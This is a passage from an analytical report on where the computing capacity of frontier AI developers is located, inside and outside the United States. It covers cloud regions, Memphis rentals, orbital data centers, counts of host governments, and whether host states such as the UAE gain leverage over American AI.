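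At the price per megawatt of Anthropic's Nscale contract, $10 billion would buy about 100 MW. The real figure may be higher, because the owner expects Tydal to be Norway's largest operating AI data center when it is finished.

In October, Anthropic signed its first lease in Canada, at Point Tupper in Nova Scotia, according to Reuters' *Anthropic signs lease for first Canadian data center* (2026). *Anthropic signs lease for $10-billion Nova Scotia data centre* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the developer, EverWind, plans to open the first 95 MW by late 2027. Haligonia's *What we've read about the $10B AI data centre* adds that the lease runs for 20 years and that EverWind wants to reach 420 MW in 2028, with its own wind farms.

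Local objections to the project resemble those in the United States. The cooling water would come from a lake that also supplies the town of Port Hawkesbury, and a provincial party wants a law to protect electricity customers. EverWind has promised to pay for the grid connection.

Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) puts Anthropic's contracted capacity at 15 GW in October 2026, of which 5.9 to 9.6 GW is for specific sites. If Tydal has 100 to 200 MW and Point Tupper reaches 420 MW, the two would make up roughly 5 to 10 percent of the capacity with a known site, similar to the share of OpenAI's announced capacity that is abroad. Anthropic's plans look firmer because it has signed contracts for both sites, but there are no reports of its chips running at either.

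### Cloud regions abroad

Anthropic's models already run outside the United States on cloud companies' chips, such as Microsoft's in the UAE. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models from many of their cloud regions. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, can use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud without a contract with Anthropic.

As with OpenAI, Epoch AI's estimate leaves out this capacity. Including it would raise Anthropic's total by roughly 25 percent, or 300,000 H100e. If half of the added capacity and none of the rest were abroad, Anthropic's foreign share at the end of 2025 would have been 10 percent. The cloud companies don't publish how much of it is abroad.

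A customer's request can run in a different country from the customer. Amazon, for example, lets customers choose whether their requests must stay within an area such as the European Union or can go to whichever region has available chips. Customers with no legal reason to keep their data in Europe may therefore use American chips at busy times.

These regions give host governments a different kind of leverage from a dedicated site, because each region that runs a model needs a complete copy of its weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on one rack of 72 Blackwell chips, which has more than 13 terabytes of fast memory. So although seizing a few thousand chips would hardly reduce Anthropic's capacity, a country with less than 1 percent of a developer's computing capacity can hold everything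 needed to run that developer's best model. Encryption makes the weights hard to extract, but cloud companies still have to protect them in every country where they offer the model.

### Google

Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used 1.58 million H100e in December 2025. The estimate's range is wide, from 1.01 to 2.55 million, because the lab shares its chips with the rest of Google. Google had perhaps 4 million H100e running at the time, about half of them for its cloud business.

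Two unknowns determine how much of the 4 million belongs to DeepMind. Part of the cloud's 2 million runs Gemini, DeepMind's model, for business customers, and Epoch counts that part as DeepMind's. Part of the other 2 million runs recommendation systems and other products, which Epoch does not count. Three possible splits produce almost exactly Epoch's median and range:

| Share of cloud half that runs Gemini | Share of other half that DeepMind uses | DeepMind's total (million H100e) |
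|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 75% | 2.5 |

Google owns nearly all of these chips, and most are TPUs. It also rents computing capacity from SpaceX. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays $920 million a month and can end the agreement on 90 days' notice from 2027. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, so its need to rent from a competitor suggests a severe shortage.

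Google's campuses in central Ohio and its three largest in Nebraska had about 870,000 H100e in May 2026, probably less than a fifth of its total. Outsiders have not confirmed where most of the rest is. Google runs more than 40 cloud regions worldwide and has for years rented out TPUs from some of them, including those in the Netherlands and Taiwan, so at least some of its AI capacity is outside the United States.

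The locations of Google's data centers are a poor guide to where its TPUs are. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) puts the capacity of all the data centers Google has built since 1999 at roughly 13 GW. At Omaha's efficiency, 4 million H100e would need about 4.8 GW, or a little over a third of that. The rest runs search, video and other ordinary software, so Google could easily have a large data center in a country where it has hardly any AI chips.

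If DeepMind's computing is spread across countries in the same way as the world's AI compute outside China, 5 to 21 percent of it is outside the United States, or about 80,000 to 330,000 H100e. The foreign share is probably lower for training and higher for Gemini inference. The planned 1 GW site in India would raise the overall foreign share considerably if Google used it mainly for AI.

### Microsoft

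Microsoft matters more as a supplier of frontier compute than as a model developer. Epoch AI has published no estimate of how much compute Microsoft uses for its own models, and its researchers say they know little about the scale of that work. Most of Microsoft's known AI capacity serves OpenAI, and Anthropic became a large customer in November 2026.

Microsoft's largest AI site with a public estimate is Fairwater Atlanta, which it probably shares with OpenAI and which has 769,000 H100e. The other Fairwater campus, in Wisconsin, is still growing and has one of the largest planned capacities in Epoch's database. Microsoft also rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and, according to Sean, told investors in October that some of it was arriving later than planned. If the delays affect the capacity Microsoft has promised to Anthropic, Anthropic could cancel that part of its contract.

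Microsoft's known AI capacity abroad is small so far. Its licensed chips in the UAE equal about 26,000 H100s. If it installed the 20,000 chips it promised in 2024 to install in Sweden, and each equals an H100, it has about 46,000 H100 equivalents in the two countries, or 6 percent of Fairwater Atlanta's capacity. This total excludes AI chips in Microsoft's more than 70 other regions worldwide, many of which offer OpenAI's models.

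Microsoft has ordered about 96,000 Vera Rubin chips at Narvik, Norway, and Sines, Portugal. They would provide an estimated 770,000 H100e, as much as Fairwater Atlanta has today. This estimate uses about 8 H100e per chip, based on about 3.1 kW per chip in Humain's Saudi Arabian order and nearly 2,600 H100e per megawatt in Epoch's projection for the Stargate campus in Shackelford County.

No other developer has so much capacity on order at named foreign sites. But all of it depends on Nscale, whose sites in Norway and Britain have already run late, so a delay is likely.

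### Meta

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, used about 1.0 million H100e in December 2025, with a range of 0.61 to 1.64 million. Meta owned 2.3 million H100e in total, some of which was not yet running. The lab's share of that total could be anywhere from about a quarter to more than two-thirds.

As at Google, the main uncertainty is how Meta divides its chips between frontier AI and other uses. Meta's recommendation systems are themselves large AI models, and outside analysts thought these systems used about half of its AI chips in mid-2025. Later that year Meta made frontier AI a priority, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". The lab's share has probably grown since, but Meta has not said by how much.

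Meta also began to rent chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025. Those contracts were too new to add much by December, but they make it harder to tell what the lab uses now, because Meta's own data centers no longer account for all its capacity.

After Prometheus in Ohio, Meta's next large AI site is Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta has said Hyperion could eventually reach 5 GW, the same as the entire campus planned in Abu Dhabi. In 2025 Meta arranged $27 billion of financing for the site through a joint venture owned 80 percent by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and 20 percent by Meta. Meta leases the buildings, and all the major participants in the project are American.

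Meta also runs its apps from data centers in Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Singapore, but there is no public evidence of a frontier cluster at any of them. The 168 MW site that Meta and Reliance announced in India in June 2026 would be Meta's first known large AI site abroad. Most users of Meta's apps live outside the United States, so the concentration of its AI computing there shows that the location of users has had little effect on where companies put their largest AI clusters.

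### SpaceXAI and its tenants

SpaceXAI used an estimated 615,000 H100e in December 2025, all in the United States. The range is narrow, from 551,000 to 700,000, because about 550,000 were at the two Colossus sites in Memphis, which outsiders have studied closely. The company reportedly also owned or used smaller sites in Portland and Georgia.

Memphis has since grown to about 1.75 million H100e, but much of the new capacity serves competitors. SpaceX rented the older site, Colossus 1, to Anthropic after running into communication delays and mismatched chips while connecting the site to its other data centers (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Anthropic then added part of Colossus 2, and the rent was $1.25 billion a month (Verdict, *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal*).

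The two companies enlarged the deal several times. Once SpaceX delivers the last of the capacity in December, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, according to 字母榜's *Anthropic要跑？* (2026), a Chinese business analysis. Colossus 1 alone has roughly 300,000 H100e. If the price per chip has stayed the same:

Anthropic's share = 300,000 × (3.1 ÷ 1.25) ≈ 740,000 H100e

Google's share = 300,000 × (0.92 ÷ 1.25) ≈ 220,000 H100e

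Together, the tenants account for about 55 percent of the capacity in Memphis. SpaceXAI would have about 790,000 H100e left, only about a quarter more than it used a year earlier, although the capacity of its sites has more than tripled. The tenants' share could be larger, because the original rent also covered part of Colossus 2.

SpaceX now gets more than half of its revenue from renting out computing capacity, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). 字母榜 reports that SpaceX's AI business brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, about half of the company's total revenue, and that a single customer, which the press identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of that total. Anthropic therefore paid roughly $5 billion, which matches the $5.0 billion it spent on computing under short-term commitments that quarter (Rijo, 2026,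 *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic says short-term capacity costs "significantly more" than capacity it rents for several years at a time, so it has a good reason to leave SpaceX once its own sites open.

Either side can cancel the contracts with 90 days' notice after initial terms that end in January and March 2027. According to an unconfirmed report in November, Anthropic would not stay beyond the middle of the year. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that he would gladly take the capacity back but expected Anthropic to stay. If Anthropic left, the chips would stay in Tennessee for a different user, so US capacity would not change.

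Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction in November and aims to add about 13 GW in 2027. They have identified more than 9 GW of possible capacity, some of which may be on SpaceX's rocket campuses, all in the United States.

Chip supply could limit this plan more than construction. At 2,600 H100e per megawatt, 13 GW of IT power would provide 34 million H100e, about as many as the world had in September 2026. The bank Nomura, cited by 字母榜, expects Musk's companies to receive 20 to 40 percent of Nvidia's main server racks in 2027. Epoch's figures imply that Nvidia will ship at least 22 million H100e in 2026. If shipments double in 2027, 40 percent of that year's total would fill about 7 GW. SpaceX could finish 13 GW of buildings in 2027 and still wait a year or more for enough chips to fill them.

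The 500 MW site announced in Saudi Arabia remains the company's only known foreign project on the ground.

### Data centers in orbit

SpaceX also wants to run AI chips in space. In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centers. Google has a smaller project, Suncatcher, and plans to launch two test satellites with TPUs by early 2027.

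The main attraction of orbital data centers is power. In some orbits, solar panels are in sunlight nearly all the time, and operators don't have to wait for a grid connection. Each square meter of panel receives about 1.36 kW of sunlight. At 25% efficiency, it produces 340 watts, so matching Abilene's 824 MW of IT power would take about 2.4 square kilometers of panels. The satellites would also need large radiators, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away.

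A satellite in orbit has no host country in the usual sense, but under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers it keeps jurisdiction and control over it. A later convention makes the launching state responsible for registration. That can be the state that launches the satellite, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facilities for it. If SpaceX launched its own satellites from Texas or Florida, the United States would register them, and American law would apply to them in orbit.

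If a Canadian company bought a satellite and had SpaceX launch it from Florida, Canada and the United States would both count as launching states and would have to agree on which of them registers it. Canada could therefore have jurisdiction over the chips on board even if they had never been in Canada.

Other governments would have little control over an American cluster in orbit. They could not cut its power or seize its chips, though they could refuse to license ground stations and radio links on their own territory. Moving capacity from foreign sites into orbit would therefore give the United States more control over it. This is a distant prospect, since SpaceX's planned 2027 expansion consists of data centers on the ground.

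### Operating capacity inside and outside the United States

In the table below, "disclosed" means the company gave the figure or the number of chips behind it, and "estimated" means outsiders worked it out. The totals are for December 2025, the latest month for which Epoch AI has published estimates. Most site figures are for late 2026, so a developer's sites can add up to more than its total. SpaceXAI's tenants also appear in Anthropic's row.

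| Developer | Total use, December 2025 (million H100e) | Inside the United States | Outside the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72), estimated | New Carlisle and SpaceX's sites: about 1.56 million H100e, estimated; other sites unknown | Dedicated sites: none reported running; cloud regions: unknown |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55), estimated | Probably 79 to 95 percent, estimated; split among sites unknown | Probably 5 to 21 percent, estimated; countries mostly unknown |
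| Microsoft | Unknown | Fairwater Atlanta: 769,000 H100e, estimated, probably shared with OpenAI; other sites mostly unknown | UAE: about 26,000 H100e, disclosed as licensed; Sweden: 20,000 chips, disclosed as planned; other regions unknown |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64), estimated | Prometheus: 770,000 H100e, estimated; other sites unknown | No frontier cluster known; location of rented chips unknown |
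| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70), estimated | Memphis: 1.75 million H100e, estimated, of which tenants use perhaps 960,000 | None known |

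## How the split changed and how many governments host each developer

At the end of 2024, the United States hosted 97 percent of the operating capacity that Epoch AI has located. In late November 2026, it hosted about 90 percent. Stargate and similar programs contributed almost nothing to that change. The foreign sites now running are mostly Chinese data centers, one campus in Malaysia and a few ordinary commercial projects.

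### Operating capacity by host country

The table shows IT power at the large sites on Epoch's list. The first two columns use the dated observations in Globaia's copy of the data, and the third adds Epoch's estimates from this autumn. The table includes a building from the day Epoch thinks it began running. Globaia's chart instead draws a straight line between observations, so it shows 3.0 GW at the end of 2024, when about 1.9 GW was running.

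The last column gives the final size of known projects, including capacity already running. Most of its foreign figures come from Europe 2031. A dash means the data include no running site.

| Host country | End of 2024 (MW) | End of 2025 (MW) | Late November 2026 (MW) | Announced final size (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,814 | About 5,600 | At most 14,100 | More than 40 |
| China | – | 401 | 875 | About 2.5 |
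| Malaysia | 50 | 50 | At least 473 | More than 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | – | 88 | 88 | More than 0.5 |
| Indonesia | – | 33 | 72 | About 0.1 |
| Norway | – | 42 | 42 | About 1.9 |
| Australia | – | – | 41 | Several hundred MW |
| Portugal | – | – | 33 | 1.2 |
| France | – | – | – | About 7.8 |
| United Arab Emirates | – | – | – | 5 |
| India | – | – | – | 5 |
| South Korea | – | – | – | 4 |
| Canada | – | – | – | 3.6 |
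| Saudi Arabia | – | – | – | 3.5 |
| Brazil | – | – | – | 2.5 |

These national shares cover only part of the world's AI compute. The included sites running at the end of 2025 had about 5.5 million H100e, while The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total above 15 million in January 2026. Epoch also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, so the American share for 2024 is too high. Small deployments, such as Microsoft's licensed chips in the UAE, are also missing.

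American sites added about 12 GW in the 23 months, and sites elsewhere added about 1.6 GW. The foreign share rose during 2025 but has not clearly risen since. It was about 13 percent at the end of January 2026, just after buildings opened in Malaysia and China. It fell to 9 percent by September because American campuses had grown faster, then rose to at least 10 percent by late November. Part of that rise comes from two Chinese sites, totaling 315 MW, that Epoch added to its list in the autumn but that may have been running for some time.

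Measured in H100e, the foreign share in September was only 6 percent, mainly because the Chinese sites do so little computing per watt.

### What the announced programs have built

OpenAI's nine American campuses have 22.8 GW of planned facility power, of which about 1.2 GW, or 5 percent, is running. The foreign projects connected with OpenAI, including those in Norway and Britain, added up to about 3 GW at their largest announced sizes. None of that is known to be running for OpenAI.

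The American sites are ahead only because of Abilene, which accounts for all of their running capacity and where builders began clearing land eight months before the Stargate announcement. Of the later campuses, only the one in Milam County, Texas, might have chips running, since its first building was due by October. The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi are therefore about as far along as any US campus Stargate has started from scratch.

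OpenAI has been quicker to back out of projects abroad, including those in Norway and Britain, which made up about a fifth of the 3 GW. It also gave up an expansion at Abilene but said it would put that capacity elsewhere.

The gap between countries is larger. Europe 2031 lists gigawatt-scale announcements totaling almost 24 GW in the UAE, India, South Korea, Canada, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, but the September data show no running site in any of those countries. In the United States, about a third of the known total is running. That share is somewhat inflated because the US total mostly leaves out projects that have only been announced.

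Once construction starts, the difference between foreign and American projects disappears. In September, the foreign sites on Epoch's list had 1.1 GW running out of a planned 2.2 GW, or 53 percent. Including all 1 GW of Stargate UAE in the planned total lowers this to 36 percent, the same as the American share (12.1 out of 33.5 GW). Foreign projects mostly stall earlier, before developers have secured power, chips and a tenant.

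BloombergNEF's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* counts 23.1 GW of data centers of all kinds under construction worldwide, of which 15.9 GW, or 69 percent, is in the United States. Sites under construction average 55 MW in the Americas but 11 MW in both Asia-Pacific and the region covering Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so few of the sites outside the United States can be frontier clusters.

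Europe 2031 projects that the American share of the world's AI compute, measured in power, will fall to just under 70 percent by 2031. For that to happen, a much larger share of the data centers announced outside the United States will have to be built than has been so far.

### How many governments host each developer

The United States alone hosts at least half of each of the six developers' capacity. The table shows the smallest number of host governments that together cover 90 and 99 percent of each developer's capacity, as a measure of concentration. It counts only capacity whose location is known and accepts Epoch's less certain guesses about who uses a site. The last two columns assume that every announced site, at home and abroad, opens at full size.

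| Developer | 90 percent, now | 99 percent, now | 90 percent, if all is built | 99 percent, if all is built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 4 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SpaceXAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Norway is OpenAI's second host country, after the United States. Epoch speculatively lists OpenAI as the user of a 42 MW site there that the cloud company CoreWeave has run since July 2025. The ten operating American sites that Epoch links to OpenAI have about 2.5 GW, so Norway has 1.7 percent of the OpenAI capacity that Epoch locates.

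Britain is the second government that hosts Google's computing capacity. Google's data center at Waltham Cross, north of London, has about 124,000 H100e, more than 20 times as much as Isambard-AI. That is 3 percent of the 3.9 million H100e at the 17 running Google sites in Globaia's September data. If Google DeepMind uses the whole site, as Epoch speculates, Britain hosts about 8 percent of the computing capacity the lab used in December 2025.

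Microsoft's capacity is the most spread out, with about 6 percent of its located H100e in Portugal, the UAE and Sweden. The Portuguese share is a first batch of 12,600 Blackwell chips at Sines, which Epoch counts as running from April 2026. Its far larger orders for Sines and Narvik would make Portugal and Norway important hosts.

For each of the others, one or two projects would add the extra governments. Anthropic would add Canada and Norway, Meta would add India, and SpaceXAI would add Saudi Arabia. Google's planned site in India would have almost a fifth of the company's known capacity. OpenAI would need the UAE to reach 99 percent, and also India and Japan if the projects there grow to their full announced size.

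The true counts could be higher, because the location of much of these companies' capacity is unknown. Under the high estimate, 16 percent of OpenAI's computing is abroad. If that share were divided among countries in the same proportions as the foreign capacity on Epoch's list, excluding China, it would take two governments to cover 90 percent of OpenAI's computing and six to cover 99 percent. Malaysia would be the largest foreign host, with only about a tenth of OpenAI's total. Cloud regions would add more countries with very small shares.

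### What 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could do

A small share of one developer's capacity can still be a lot of computing. With chips like those at Abilene, the two finished buildings at the UAE–US campus (200 MW) would provide about 240,000 H100e. That is more than twice what OpenAI used worldwide at the end of 2023, but only about 3.4 percent of what it probably uses now.

At its peak, each H100e does 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. Training runs never reach the peak, so suppose that the cluster averages 30 percent of it:

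Operations per second = 240,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 1.4 × 10^20

That is about 1.2 × 10^25 operations a day. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so the cluster could repeat it in less than two days. A 90-day run would use more than 50 times as much computing as GPT-4's training did.

A training run of that size would still be useful to a leading developer. Abilene had about the same amount of power running in April 2026 (206 MW). OpenAI has trained GPT-5.5 there, though it may also have used other sites.

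The cluster's 240,000 H100e could also serve about 280 million people, 25 times the population of the UAE, if it served as many users per H100e as OpenAI does. OpenAI has around one billion users, according to Epoch AI, and used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve them. Half of its capacity at the end of that year was about 870,000 H100e. The cluster would serve fewer people if it ran newer models that do more computing per answer.

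### The argument that host states gain leverage

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that sites abroad could make the United States dependent on their hosts. If a significant part of American AI relied on foreign sites, a host government could use them to put pressure on Washington in a diplomatic dispute, because replacing the data centers would be expensive and take too long to help. The United States might also take on new security commitments to defend the sites.

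The paper compares this with the world's reliance on chip factories in Taiwan, but calls the analogy imperfect and says AI data centers are unlikely ever to become so concentrated. It discusses which kinds of work should run in which countries rather than opposing foreign hosting in general, and its main concerns are training and the inference that developers do for research.

No foreign country comes close to holding a significant part of American AI capacity today. The analogy with Taiwan is weaker than Brookings suggests, because few factories outside Taiwan can make the most advanced chips, while campuses in Texas can run the same hardware as one in Abu Dhabi. But the Brookings argument is mostly about the future, and the UAE could host a much larger share of one developer's capacity within a few years. How much leverage it would gain depends on who owns the chips, who controls the supply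 of new ones, and what the chips are used for.

#### American ownership

American ownership can't stop a host from cutting the power or taking the building, but the host would gain little by seizing the chips, because they age quickly. The 200 MW cluster would have about a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity. After two years without new chips, it would have less than 2 percent of the largest site's capacity if the largest sites keep growing at the recent pace. Ownership therefore makes seizure unattractive, but a host can threaten an interruption without keeping the chips.

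The UAE also has computing capacity in the United States that it could lose. G42's subsidiary Core42 owns chips at Lake Mariner in New York State. In Globaia's data, they amount to 58 MW and about 72,000 H100e, nearly three times the capacity of Microsoft's licensed chips in the UAE.

#### Control over chip supply

The US government's threat to withhold further chips is strongest while the UAE campus is in its early stages. The UAE has buildings for 200 MW of a planned 5 GW, so 96 percent of the plan still depends on future shipments. Once the campus is full, the US could withhold only replacement chips, which might not matter for several years.

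A host government can switch off a data center in minutes, while a halt in chip exports takes years to have its full effect. Export controls are therefore more useful for deterring a dispute than for ending one quickly. The July 2026 exemptions also made them slower to use against the UAE.

#### Moving inference and rebuilding training

A developer with spare chips can move inference quickly. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can copy a 2-terabyte model in less than three minutes, and the developer probably already has copies elsewhere.

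Finding spare chips is harder. Replacing 240,000 H100e would cost around $1 billion a month at about the rate Anthropic first paid SpaceX, if anyone had that many to rent. Without replacements, the developer would have to limit usage or take chips away from research. A host could therefore use a small cluster to do the developer real damage, but not to shut down its service.

Training depends more on the size of the largest site than on a country's total share. A developer can copy a half-finished model as easily as a finished one, but it needs a comparable cluster to continue training it. OpenAI could move a training run from 200 MW of capacity in Abu Dhabi to Abilene within days if it displaced other work there. Without such a cluster, it would need about two years to build one in the United States.

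The UAE's leverage therefore depends partly on the order in which sites open. At its full 1 GW, Stargate UAE would be larger than Abilene. If it reached that size before OpenAI's bigger campuses in Texas and New Mexico opened, OpenAI might run its largest training jobs there and have no equally large site to fall back on. The UAE would have far less leverage with the same number of chips if the American campuses opened first.

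None of these protections would help against an attack by a third country. Brookings notes that no agreement with a host can guarantee a data center's physical safety. If an Iranian strike disabled the 200 MW cluster, the developer would face the same cost of $1 billion a month for replacement chips, and the UAE would lose its buildings as well.
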